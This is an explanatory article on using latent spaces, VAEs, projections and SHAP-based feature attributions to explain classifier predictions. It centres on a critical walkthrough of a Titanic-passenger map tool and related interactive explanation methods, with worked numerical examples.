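# Exploring a latent space to understand a classifier's predictions

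## What a latent space is and how it can explain a classifier

A latent space is the space of coordinates that a trained neural network assigns to its inputs, usually with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. A photograph of a million pixels may become a point with a few dozen coordinates, and similar photographs tend to be close together. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the output of machine-learning systems understandable to people, have built tools that let a user move around such a space, look at the cases near a given one and see how a classifier's prediction changes from place to place.

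Suppose a classifier is trained on the passenger records of the Titanic to predict who survived. It receives the record of a 40-year-old man travelling in third class and outputs a survival probability of 10%. That record is an instance, one case given to the classifier. The classifier is a black box to the user, who can submit other records and see the predictions without examining its inner workings. One way to explain the 10% is to show passengers with similar records and the predictions they received. Another is to show how much sex, class and age each moved the probability, and a third is to give a small change to the record that would reverse the prediction. A latent-space tool can show all of these on one screen. The tool is interactive if the display responds to what the user selects or changes, and static if the user can only look at it.

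People may like such a tool even if it doesn't help them do a task better, and it may help them do a task better without improving their understanding of the classifier. Evidence that a tool has one of these benefits is therefore weak evidence that it has the others.

### Encoders, decoders and the weight β

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an instance x into latent coordinates z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts both networks to make this approximation as close to x as possible. Because z holds fewer numbers than x, it loses some detail and keeps mostly the information useful for reconstructing x.

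Nothing in that procedure governs the empty stretches between known points. Decode a point halfway between two passengers and the result may be no plausible passenger at all. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, addresses this. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder, that training fits together. For each instance the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every latent coordinate, so that the instance occupies a small cloud instead of a single point. The decoder then has to reconstruct the instance from a random draw out of that cloud. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

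loss = reconstruction error + β × divergence from the prior

In symbols this is −E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). Here q(z|x) is the instance's cloud, E is the average over draws from it, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original instance. The prior p(z) is the same for all instances, usually a normal distribution centred on zero with spread 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the cloud and the prior coincide and grows as they differ more. With this normal prior, KL for one coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), where μ and σ are the cloud's mean and spread. The KL term therefore penalises placing an instance precisely or far from the rest. It is 0 for a cloud with mean 0 and spread 1, but rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2, or to about 1.8 if the spread shrinks to 0.1.

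The divergence penalty is why neighbours in a VAE tend to resemble each other. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), the penalty pushes the clouds together until they overlap, so a draw from one instance's cloud may decode as another instance. These mix-ups add the least reconstruction error when the two instances are alike, so the loss is lowest when similar instances are side by side.

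The weight β sets the strength of this pressure. With β = 0 only the reconstruction error is left, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and β = 1 gives the original VAE. Burgess and colleagues compared β = 1 with β = 150 on images of a single blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The standard VAE spread these two factors over four latent coordinates, while the VAE with β = 150 used two. Most small steps in the standard VAE's latent space moved the blob slightly, but some made it jump, and near those jumps the decoder sometimes drew two blobs. A larger β also reduces detail. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) traces this loss to the divergence term, which on average includes the amount of information that z carries about x, so penalising the term more removes some of that information. Someone exploring a space with a high β therefore sees smoother changes but blurrier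 instances.

A conditional VAE receives extra information, called the condition, along with the instance. *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) introduced the method to generate outputs from an input, such as the missing quarters of a handwritten digit from the remaining ones. The condition can also be a class label. In *Structured Variational Inference for Simulating Populations of Radio Galaxies* (2021), the encoder receives the label with the image, and the decoder receives it with z. *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space* (Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues, 2022) uses the black box's own prediction as the label, which makes a method for generating data useful for examining a classifier.

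### Three latent spaces and what nearness means in each

The numbers in a neural network classifier's hidden layers already form latent spaces. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, class these as embeddings, which map instances to coordinates but provide no way to map coordinates back to instances. Two instances lie close together in a hidden layer when the classifier has computed nearly the same values from them. If it ignores age, a man of 30 and a man of 60 in the same class may have almost identical coordinates. Hidden layers reflect the classifier more directly than any other latent space, but close neighbours in a late layer will almost always share a prediction because so little computation remains, so the user learns little from their agreement. Classifiers built from decision trees have no hidden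 layers to examine.

Bodria and colleagues train a conditional VAE on the instances together with the classifier's predictions. They intend a position on their map to reflect both a passenger's features and the predicted label. The distance between two passengers then depends on both, and the user cannot tell from the distance alone how much each contributes. The method also does not guarantee that the classes separate. Where the decoder receives the label directly, the latent vector z does not need to encode it, so the user has to check the finished map to see whether passengers are grouped by prediction.

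The remaining option is to train a generator on the data alone and add the classifier afterwards. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) does this with a β-VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A user picks a location, the decoder produces an image for it, and the classifier labels that image. Instances are close in this space when they resemble each other, regardless of how the classifier treats them. The men of 30 and 60 are apart if reconstructing their images requires information about their ages, whether or not the classifier uses age. Two neighbours can look nearly identical and still get opposite predictions, which shows where the classifier's output is sensitive.

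The data-only space has a weakness because every view of the classifier passes through the decoder. Vanbrabant and colleagues call theirs a proxy rather than a faithful picture of the classifier's decision space, and warn that points beyond the known data may decode to images unlike anything in it. They are more confident about points between known instances, which they say always lie in a relevant part of the data. That seems too strong, since Burgess and colleagues found jumps and doubled blobs inside the space of a standard VAE. If an odd prediction turns up halfway between two images, one should check the decoded image before blaming the classifier.

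In any of these spaces, a tool can find an instance's neighbourhood with the k nearest neighbours method, which measures the distance from the instance to every stored instance and keeps the k closest. The usual distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. If the instance is at (0, 0) and the stored instances are at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4), the distances are 1, 2 and 5, so k = 2 returns the first two. The method always returns k instances, however distant they are, so a display that leaves out the distances can present a poor match as a similar case.

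### From many dimensions to a map

Most latent spaces have more than two dimensions, so most tools need a projection, a rule that places each point on a flat map. An inverse projection converts a spot on the map back to a point in the latent space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and uses positions along the two as map coordinates. It is linear and fast, and it is the only one of the three methods described here with a simple inverse. Multiplying each map coordinate by its direction and adding the results to the average point gives an approximation of the original point that lacks the variation along the discarded directions.

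t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points on the map until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. This often produces clusters that look clear. t-SNE learns positions only for the points it is given and has no formula for the space between them, so a blank spot on the map doesn't correspond to any particular instance.

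UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs, then arranges the map so that linked points stay together. Like t-SNE, it favours local neighbourhoods over large distances. Vanbrabant and colleagues say that both methods typically provide no meaningful inverse. All three projections distort distances, so two points that touch on the map may be far apart in the latent space.

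### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

A feature attribution is a set of numbers saying how much each input feature contributed to a model's output for one instance. The most widely used version comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who named it SHAP and based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperate. Write v(S) for the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

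φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already known. The first is a weight, and its effect is to average that change over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

Take the third-class passenger, with invented numbers. When no feature is known the expected survival probability is 0.40.

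| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| sex | 0.22 |
| class | 0.28 |
| age | 0.40 |
| sex and class | 0.16 |
| sex and age | 0.16 |
| class and age | 0.28 |
| sex, class and age | 0.10 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 when no other feature is known, 1/6 when one other is known and 1/3 when both are. For sex this gives (1/3)(−0.18) + (1/6)(−0.12) + (1/6)(−0.24) + (1/3)(−0.18) = −0.18. The same calculation gives −0.09 for class and −0.03 for age. Adding these three values to the reference output gives the prediction, 0.40 − 0.18 − 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.10. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it holds for every instance. Age alone doesn't change the output, but it lowers the output by 0.06 once sex is known, so its weighted average is slightly negative.

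Most classifiers cannot run with features missing, so in practice v(S) is an estimate. Bodria and colleagues use an approximation called Kernel SHAP, which they describe as filling in each missing feature with its average over the dataset. Unusually, they apply it to a passenger's position on the map instead of the survival prediction, and they draw the values as arrows.

LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of an instance by switching parts of it off, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, although Lundberg and Lee show that with LIME's usual settings these coefficients need not add up to the prediction, whereas SHAP values do.

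A counterfactual is a changed version of an instance that receives a different prediction, such as the same man with a first-class ticket, if that raises his probability above one half. Useful counterfactuals change little and remain plausible. A latent space helps keep them plausible because a decoder trained on real cases tends to return something like them, whereas changing pixels or table entries one by one can flip a prediction with an input that resembles no real case. Vanbrabant and colleagues describe two existing methods. REVISE searches for the smallest latent change whose decoded instance crosses the decision boundary, and C-CHVAE samples in a sphere around the starting instance. With an interactive map, users search for themselves. The map can also show an interpolation, a series of instances decoded along a path, so that users see roughly where the prediction changes.

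### How studies measure understanding

The most direct test is to ask people which features the model uses. Ross and colleagues describe an early version in which researchers interviewed users and subtracted their inaccurate statements about a model from their accurate ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such answers can differ from people's ability to predict what a model will do. Its 200 participants saw curves with highlighted stretches and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The true rule was whether the relevant stretch held a peak or a valley. Of the 51 people whose highlights were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 test curves correctly, but only 12 of those 23 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one and two found no pattern. Another 51 people saw highlights that overlapped the true region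 by 85%. Of these, 17 named the rule, but nine of the 17 predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. A correct answer is therefore fair evidence that someone has found the pattern, but people who answer wrongly may still have learned something. Baer and colleagues could check the answers because they had written the rule themselves. With a real black box, the answer key may be only another estimate, such as a set of SHAP values.

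In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines it, the person changes an attribute so that the model's prediction changes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) argues that changing an input is the more sensitive test of understanding, since someone may know a few things that sway a model without knowing how everything combines. Participants edited hotel reviews to reverse a classifier's verdict of genuine or fake. For a simple linear classifier, people who saw its word weights as highlights flipped the verdict on 36.7% of reviews during their training, against 8.2% for people without highlights. After the highlights were removed, the first group flipped 16.0% and the second 15.0%, though the first group's edits still lowered the classifier's confidence somewhat more, by 8.9 points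 against 5.9.

Most of the gain depended on having the display in view. The same caution applies even more to a map coloured by predicted class, where a user can find a change in prediction by moving from one colour into the next. Success at this task shows that the tool works as a search aid. To show that users have learned something about the classifier, researchers need to test them without the map, or at least ask them why the prediction changed.

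A third measure is what people do when the classifier is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of this kind. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These need to be counted separately because overall accuracy hides them. Someone who follows every suggestion of a system that is right 75% of the time will score 75% without any understanding. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted them separately in an experiment where 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's decisions overall, but they also made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. When most of the advice is right, this can raise accuracy without helping anyone catch an error.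 Even if people did reject more wrong advice, that would not show that they understood the system, since a person who knows cars can reject a bad price without knowing how the system arrived at it.

Studies also ask people whether they understood the system or trust it. Their answers are a good measure of whether they like a tool, but a poor measure of anything else. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of participants shown fully correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown highlights that overlapped the true region by only 55%, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already found that people's quality ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation.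 Trust is even further removed from understanding. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and a person can trust a system highly without ever checking its advice.

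## A map of Titanic passengers with arrows for feature contributions

Bodria and colleagues published their Titanic tool in 2022 without testing it on users, so the argument for it depends on its design. Its classifier is an xgboost model, which predicts whether a passenger survived by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. A conditional VAE then places the 1,310 passengers on a map. Its encoder A takes a passenger's features x and predicted survival probability ŷ and returns a position z = A(x, ŷ).

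The latent space has only two dimensions, so the tool can display it directly, without a projection such as PCA or t-SNE. However, the encoder has to summarise each passenger in two numbers. *Understanding and Exploiting the Latent Space to improve Machine Learning models eXplainability* (Bodria, 2023), a doctoral thesis that describes the tool in more detail, gives the number of features as 60. The map shows passengers in red if the classifier predicts that they survived and in blue otherwise. Most of the blue points are in the lower right, while the red ones are more scattered.

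### How the arrows lead to a passenger

The colours don't explain why a passenger is in one place and not another. The encoder is no help either, since it is a neural network and as hard to read as the classifier. Bodria and colleagues therefore compute SHAP values for the encoder's output. SHAP divides a single number among the features, but a position consists of two numbers, so each feature gets one value for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. Together the two values make an arrow. The arrows start from a reference point ẑ, the position of a passenger who has the average value of every feature, and they add up to the position of the passenger in question:

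z = ẑ + φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₘ)

Here m is the number of features and φ(xᵢ) is the arrow for feature i. Suppose the average passenger is at (0.5, 1.0) and only four features affect one man's position. The coordinates in this table are invented.

| Feature added | Arrow | Position reached |
|---|---|---|
| none | | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Title | (0.2, −1.4) | (0.7, −0.4) |
| Cabin | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.6, −0.5) |
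| Age | (0.3, 0.2) | (1.9, −0.3) |
| Class | (0.1, −0.3) | (2.0, −0.6) |

The tool draws the arrows end to end, starting with the most important feature. The arrow for title is about 1.4 units long and points almost straight down, and the arrow for cabin is about 0.9 units long and points right. The arrows show that the man is low on the map mainly because of his title, and far to the right mainly because of his cabin.

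The arrows on the actual map are estimates. With 60 features there are 2⁶⁰ possible sets of known features, more than a billion billion, so Kernel SHAP tries a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Filling in averages for the missing features also produces unrealistic passengers. For example, in a column that holds 1 for men and 0 for women, the passenger at the reference point has a fraction. The encoder was not trained on such passengers, but the arrows depend on where it places them.

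### Sliders, groups and the walkthrough

Next to the map are sliders for the ten features with the largest SHAP values. Each slider marks the feature's minimum, maximum and average, and a small arrow beside it shows which way the passenger will move. When a user drags a slider, the tool creates a new passenger with the chosen value, runs the classifier on it, recomputes the SHAP values and redraws the arrows. Clicking on a point loads that passenger's features into the sliders, but this works only for points already on the map. The decoder could in principle turn an empty spot into a plausible passenger, though Bodria and colleagues don't describe using it this way.

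The lower half of the screen lets the user compare two groups of passengers. The user selects one group on each of two copies of the map, and the tool draws a violin plot for each feature, which is widest at the group's most common values. The tool sorts the features by how much their averages differ between the groups, with the largest difference first. This order can hide a difference. If everyone in one group is 40 and the other group is half 10-year-olds and half 70-year-olds, both groups average 40, so age will be at the end of the list.

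In the walkthrough, Bodria and colleagues select a cluster of mostly blue points on the right and a redder cluster near the top. Sex and Title differ most between the two. Everyone in the blue cluster is a man with a low title, and the researchers conclude that Sex and Title are correlated in the data and that men with low titles had little chance of survival. They then pick a passenger from the blue cluster. His Title is below average, and the arrow beside that slider points towards the red cluster. Raising Title from 1 to 4 moves him into a cluster of mostly predicted survivors, and higher values move him further up. In the invented example, if the change reversed Title's arrow to (−0.2, 1.4) and left the other arrows unchanged, the man would move from (2.0, −0.6) to (1.6, 2.2).

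Bodria adds that Title and Cabin are the two most important features, but only Title can move a passenger from the blue cluster to the red one, because Cabin mostly moves passengers sideways. Only 19 of the 60 features have a SHAP score above zero, which Bodria takes to mean that many of the features "do not represent our data at all". But the scores come from the encoder, which has to drop most features to summarize each passenger in two numbers, whether or not those features matter to the data or to the classifier.

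The walkthrough demonstrates the display well but omits the number a user would most want, the survival probability after the change. Bodria and colleagues report that the passenger arrived among predicted survivors, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier now predicts he survives. They themselves recommend the map for finding close neighbours with different predictions. It is also unclear what kind of passenger he has become, because they don't list which title each number stands for. Titles such as Mr and Mrs went with sex, so changing his Title but not his Sex may produce a combination that no real passenger could have had.

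### The short arrow for Sex

Bodria and colleagues end the walkthrough by inferring from the low SHAP value for sex that "our model is only looking at the feature 'Title'" to tell passengers apart. They don't specify which model they mean. The inference is reasonable for the encoder, at least for this passenger, but it doesn't follow for the xgboost classifier, because the SHAP values explain a position on the map, not a prediction.

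A toy case shows how much the two can differ. The classifier uses only sex and gives every woman a survival probability of 0.9 and every man 0.1. Half the passengers are women, so the average prediction is 0.5, and a passenger with the average value for sex also gets 0.5. The encoder sets the horizontal coordinate from age and the vertical coordinate to 5ŷ. A woman of average age has a horizontal coordinate of 0, so she is at (0, 4.5). The arrow for her sex depends on what happens to ŷ while SHAP replaces her features with averages.

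| Treatment of ŷ during SHAP | Reference point | Arrow for sex | Arrow for ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at her own prediction, 0.9 | (0, 4.5) | (0, 0) | none |
| Recomputed for each altered copy | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2.0) | none |
| Treated as one more feature | (0, 2.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 2.0) |

The encoder in this example depends on sex only through the prediction ŷ. If the tool keeps ŷ at 0.9 when it changes her sex, she doesn't move on the map, so sex gets no arrow even though it alone decides her prediction. If the tool reruns the classifier for every altered copy, sex gets the whole vertical shift. If it treats ŷ as a separate feature, ŷ gets the shift and sex again gets no arrow.

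Bodria and colleagues do not say which treatment they use, nor does Bodria in the thesis. Their formula has an arrow for each passenger feature and none for the prediction, which counts against the third treatment. They also describe a single reference point for the whole map. If ŷ stayed at each passenger's own value, men and women would have different reference points, at (0, 0.5) and (0, 4.5) in the toy case. Recomputing ŷ is therefore the most likely of the three treatments, but this evidence is weak because the paper has z = A(x, ŷ) in one place and z = A(x) in another. Running the classifier again when a slider moves doesn't show which treatment is used, since that gives a prediction for the new passenger and not for the copies that SHAP makes of that passenger. The source code, which Bodria and colleagues say is on GitHub, would show it.

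Even if they do recompute ŷ, a short arrow for Sex would be poor evidence that the classifier ignores sex. According to Bodria, the decoder of the conditional VAE receives ŷ as well as z, so z need not encode information that is already in ŷ. In the toy case, ŷ fully determines a passenger's sex, and training could easily produce an encoder that uses age for both coordinates and ignores sex and ŷ. Sex would then get no arrow under any of the three treatments, even though it decides every prediction.

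Sex and Title also overlap, so an encoder that outputs only two numbers gains little by encoding both, and it may encode Title even if the classifier relies on Sex. The researchers' conclusion could still be true, because Sex may well add little to an xgboost model that already has Title. They could have checked by computing SHAP values for the survival probability itself, or by moving the Sex slider and reading the classifier's new output.

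Because the encoder receives the classifier's predictions, some of the grouping by class may come from that input and not reflect similarity between passengers. If the vertical coordinate were 5ŷ, for example, red and blue points would separate neatly even with random predictions. The scattered red points suggest that ŷ doesn't dominate the actual map. Bodria and colleagues don't report a control for this effect, but one could measure it by shuffling the predictions among the passengers, retraining the conditional VAE and checking how well the colours separate.

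The same problem applies to the man with the new title. Moving the slider gives the encoder a new Title and possibly a new ŷ, and either could move him up the map. If ŷ causes most of the movement, his arrival among the red points mainly shows the classifier's new output indirectly.

### Whether an arrow reverses at the average

Users are supposed to be able to predict which way a slider will move a passenger. Bodria and colleagues give the example of an age feature that runs from 0 to 100, with an average of 40. If an age of 80 has a SHAP value of 0.6, they write, an age of 40 has a value of 0 and an age of 20 has a negative value. Bodria applies the same rule to the arrows, and says that arrows for values above the average always point in the opposite direction from arrows for values below it.

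The rule holds for a linear effect. If the effect of age on one coordinate of the map doesn't depend on the other features, it could be a straight line, 0.015 × (age − 40), or a U-shaped curve, 0.000375 × (age − 40)². Both equal 0 at age 40 and 0.6 at age 80.

| Age | SHAP value, linear effect | SHAP value, U-shaped effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

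With the U-shaped effect, age contributes in the same direction for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. The contribution at 40 is always zero, because replacing 40 with the average age, also 40, changes nothing. The method doesn't require contributions to have opposite signs above and below the average.

Bodria and colleagues attribute the flip to the linear regression inside Kernel SHAP. But that regression estimates, for one passenger, how the output changes depending on whether each feature is known. It doesn't fit a line through different ages, so it doesn't imply that a contribution will double when a value's distance from the average doubles, or change sign when the value crosses the average.

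On a map, the arrow can also change direction. If age has the linear effect 0.01 × (age − 40) on the horizontal coordinate and the U-shaped effect on the vertical one, its arrow is (0.4, 0.6) at age 80 and (−0.2, 0.15) at age 20. A user who expected the arrow to reverse along the same line would predict (−0.2, −0.3) at age 20 and look for the passenger below the reference point, but the arrow points up.

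How much this matters depends on whether the tool recomputes the arrows after every change. If it does, the redrawn arrows reflect the curve and only the hint beside the slider is wrong. Bodria describes recomputation, but also a shortcut in which the tool calculates positions only at each feature's extreme values and interpolates linearly between them. The U-shaped effect is 0.60 at age 0 and 1.35 at age 100, so a straight line gives 0.90 at age 40, where the true value is 0. Decision trees make such errors more likely because their output stays flat and then jumps at a threshold, and those jumps reach the encoder through ŷ.

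### Later work by the same group

Bodria's thesis makes a sharper criticism than any of these, which is that the tool explains one black box with another. When something on the map looks wrong, the fault may be in the classifier or in the autoencoder. "We will never know who is right and wrong", Bodria writes. Training is also unstable, so different runs can produce very different maps. An arrow that points towards the survivors in one run may be short or point elsewhere in the next, even with the same classifier and passengers.

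The group's *Interpretable Latent Space to Enable Counterfactual Explanations* (Bodria, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a linear encoder, which makes each coordinate a weighted sum of the features. Every feature then has a fixed direction, so its arrow is exact, needs no SHAP estimate and does reverse at the average. Training chooses the weights so that instances that are similar in the original data stay close together. Bodria tested this by drawing sets of three instances and checking whether the order of their distances was the same in latent space. On a census dataset used for predicting income, the order was preserved in 96% of cases with the linear method, called ILS, and in 72% with an ordinary VAE. Guessing would give 50%. Closeness on a VAE map is therefore only a rough guide to how similar people are.

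ILS has costs of its own. A linear map can't represent complicated data well, and Bodria calls its counterfactuals for handwritten digits confusing. It also builds the space before any classifier exists, so the space contains no information about predictions. Bodria and Guidotti (2022), in *Transparent Latent Space Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, took the approach further with a counterfactual method called T-LACE. The thesis then describes CP-ILS, which brings the black box's prediction back in and gives it a direction of its own:

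z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w_ŷ ŷ

This is the third treatment from the toy case, now made explicit, so a user can see how much of a position comes from the features and how much from the prediction. To find a counterfactual, CP-ILS takes a small step from the instance along the direction w_ŷ. It calculates the smallest changes to the features, measured by the sum of their squares, that would produce the new position, then checks whether the black box's prediction has changed. If not, it takes a longer step. A feature with a weight of zero therefore never changes, even if it decides the prediction. A weight of exactly zero is unlikely, since training favors maps that keep dissimilar instances apart, but a feature with small weights may still be hard for the search to find.

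In an example from *Counterfactual and Prototypical Explanations for Tabular Data via Interpretable Latent Space* (Bodria, Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2024), the black box gives a married man of 48 a probability of 0.754 of earning more than $50,000 a year. CP-ILS finds that changing only his marital status lowers this to 0.350, and that changing only his occupation to a blue-collar job lowers it to 0.192. For that dataset and type of classifier, CP-ILS changed 1.1 features on average, while three competing methods changed between 2.1 and 7.0. A counterfactual with few changes is easy to read, but it isn't necessarily typical of its new class. Among the ten real cases nearest to each CP-ILS counterfactual, about two thirds belonged to a different class, against 37% for the best competitor on this measure. The paper reports that CP-ILS gave more robust, plausible and accurate explanations than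 its competitors under most conditions.

CP-ILS still explains positions and searches for changed predictions separately. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with a method called ILLUME. It trains a neural network that gives each instance its own set of linear weights, W(x), and calculates the instance's position as z = W(x)x. A second, simple model then learns to predict the black box's output from these positions. If that model is linear, multiplying each feature's contribution to the position by the model's weights gives the feature's contribution to the prediction.

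Suppose that in the simple model for the Titanic passenger, the log-odds of survival, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, rise by 1.0 for each unit up the map and fall by 0.4 for each unit to the right. Of the invented arrows, Title's (0.2, −1.4) then contributes −1.48 and Cabin's (0.9, −0.1) contributes −0.46. Cabin's arrow is almost two thirds as long as Title's but has less than a third of the effect. Age has a longer arrow than Class but contributes only +0.08, compared with −0.34 for Class, so a user who judged importance by arrow length would rank these two in the wrong order.

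ILLUME also doesn't need ŷ to place an instance. It uses the black box's predictions in training, but afterwards the network places an instance from its features alone. However, the contributions are only as good as the simple model's imitation of the black box. The weights W(x) are also specific to one instance, so if a user moved a slider, the weights would change along with the feature, and the old arrows would not reliably predict where the passenger goes.

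Piaggesi and colleagues evaluate ILLUME on computational measures such as accuracy, robustness and speed, as Bodria does with ILS and CP-ILS. None of these measures shows whether a person learns anything from an arrow. In 2022 Bodria and colleagues planned a survey in which users would solve specific explanation tasks with the Titanic interface. Bodria's 2023 thesis presents the interface again but reports no tests with participants. Bodria nevertheless writes there that other research has proved interactive feedback essential for understanding a black box, and that this tool is no exception. No user study of the interface appears to have been published since. Rinzivillo, one of its designers, has since worked on another interface, which has sliders for the latent dimensions of a β-VAE trained on medical images. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, by Metta,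 Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, describes that interface but does not test the Titanic arrows.

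## Other ways to connect nearby cases with feature attributions

The arrows on the Titanic map divide a passenger's position among the passenger's features. Other tools also show nearby cases and features together, but they explain a movement across the map, a group of similar attributions, a region the user has selected, or a single prediction. Their screens can look alike, so a user who doesn't know what a tool explains can easily misread it.

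### Dragging a point across the map

In *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration*, Cavallo and Demiralp (2018) built a tool called Praxis. The user can edit one of a point's features to see where the point would move on the map, or drag the point to see how its feature values would have to change.

On a PCA map, short calculations can convert a change in the features into a movement of the point, and a movement into a change in the features. If E holds the two directions PCA found, changing the features by Δx moves the point by Δy = Δx E. Many different changes produce the same movement, so when the user drags a point by Δy, Praxis picks the change with the smallest sum of squares, Δx = Δy Eᵀ.

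Suppose the horizontal direction gives the first feature a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.6, and the vertical direction uses only a third feature. Raising the first feature by 1 moves the point 0.8 to the right. If the user drags the point 1 to the right, Praxis raises the first feature by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, which moves the point by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. Raising the first feature alone by 1.25 would have put the point in the same place. Dragging therefore tends to change many features a little, even when changing one would be enough. The user can lock features or limit their range, and Praxis then darkens the parts of the map that the point can't reach.

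Praxis also draws the path a point would follow as each feature goes from its lowest to its highest value in the data. In one example, a fictional analyst explores eight development indices for 34 countries. Portugal's longest path is for student skills, but no realistic increase in that score would bring Portugal close to Korea. Changing life satisfaction doesn't visibly move Portugal. Units may partly explain the difference. Student skills scores are around 500, life satisfaction is scored out of ten, and Cavallo and Demiralp describe centring the data for PCA but don't mention rescaling it. If the indices kept their own units, student skills would dominate the map because its numbers are the largest.

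Praxis also works with autoencoders, using the decoder to generate the new instance. Dragging a picture of a boot towards the sneakers shortens its neck and flattens its heel. None of these examples includes a classifier. The user would have to run one on the instance that Praxis produces, whose quality is limited by the inverse projection. Cavallo and Demiralp support the design with scenarios about fictional analysts and measurements of speed and accuracy, so it is unclear how well it would work for real users.

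### Neighbours by features and neighbours by attributions

Two cases can have nearly the same features and still get their predictions for different reasons. Take an invented classifier that gives every woman on the Titanic a survival probability of 0.8, every boy under 16 a probability of 0.6 and every older male 0.1. Half the passengers are women, and a fifth of each sex are under 16, so the average prediction is 0.5. The SHAP values for three male passengers are:

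| Passenger | SHAP value for sex | SHAP value for age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | −0.200 | +0.300 | 0.6 |
| Aged 17 | −0.325 | −0.075 | 0.1 |
| Aged 50 | −0.325 | −0.075 | 0.1 |

The 17-year-old's nearest neighbour by features is the boy of 15. The two are 0.395 apart by attributions, while the 17-year-old and the man of 50 are at the same point. A map of features is therefore useful for finding similar passengers, and a map of attributions for finding passengers whose predictions have the same explanation.

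SUBPLEX, which Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *SUBPLEX*, designed for data scientists, draws the second kind of map. It takes a SHAP or LIME attribution for every case, groups similar attributions into clusters and projects them onto a map with UMAP. Attributions are often noisy, so the user can mark some features as important. The distance between cases i and j is then

d = √( α Σ (differences on marked features)² + β Σ (differences on the others)² )

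with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 by default. In the invented example, the passengers aged 15 and 17 are 0.358 apart if the user marks age, but only 0.168 apart if the user marks sex.

SUBPLEX suggests marking features whose attributions vary little within a cluster, differ between clusters and are large in at least one cluster. Marking such features naturally makes the clusters look cleaner, so clean clusters are weak evidence that the classifier has distinct ways of reaching its predictions. Marking can still recover real structure, as Yuan and colleagues show in a synthetic test on wines. SHAP values showed three groups that were not visible in the LIME attributions until the researchers marked the features related to proline, an amino acid. But they already knew that the classifier relied mainly on proline.

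In their main example, a fictional developer examines a model of loan defaults with 22 features. She marks five of them, gets clearer clusters and notices that the average age of an applicant's accounts matters most in one cluster. She then compares attributions directly and finds that this feature has a stronger influence when it is below 50 months or above 120. The last step is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the clusters.

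Yuan and colleagues showed this example to eight data scientists at a commercial bank, one of whom had helped with the design, and interviewed each for about half an hour. All eight liked the interactivity, and seven preferred having the tool inside their coding environment. One pointed out that a different projection could change the result of the analysis. The data scientists did not have to complete a task, so the interviews don't establish whether SUBPLEX helped them understand a model.

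A second tool, the R package cheem, shows the two kinds of map side by side. *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour* describes its use with random forests. The user selects a misclassified case and compares it with a correctly classified one that has similar features. The tool then computes a weighted sum of each case's features, using the misclassified case's SHAP values as weights, and places the cases along a line according to their sums. The user can change one weight with a slider and watch the classes separate or merge.

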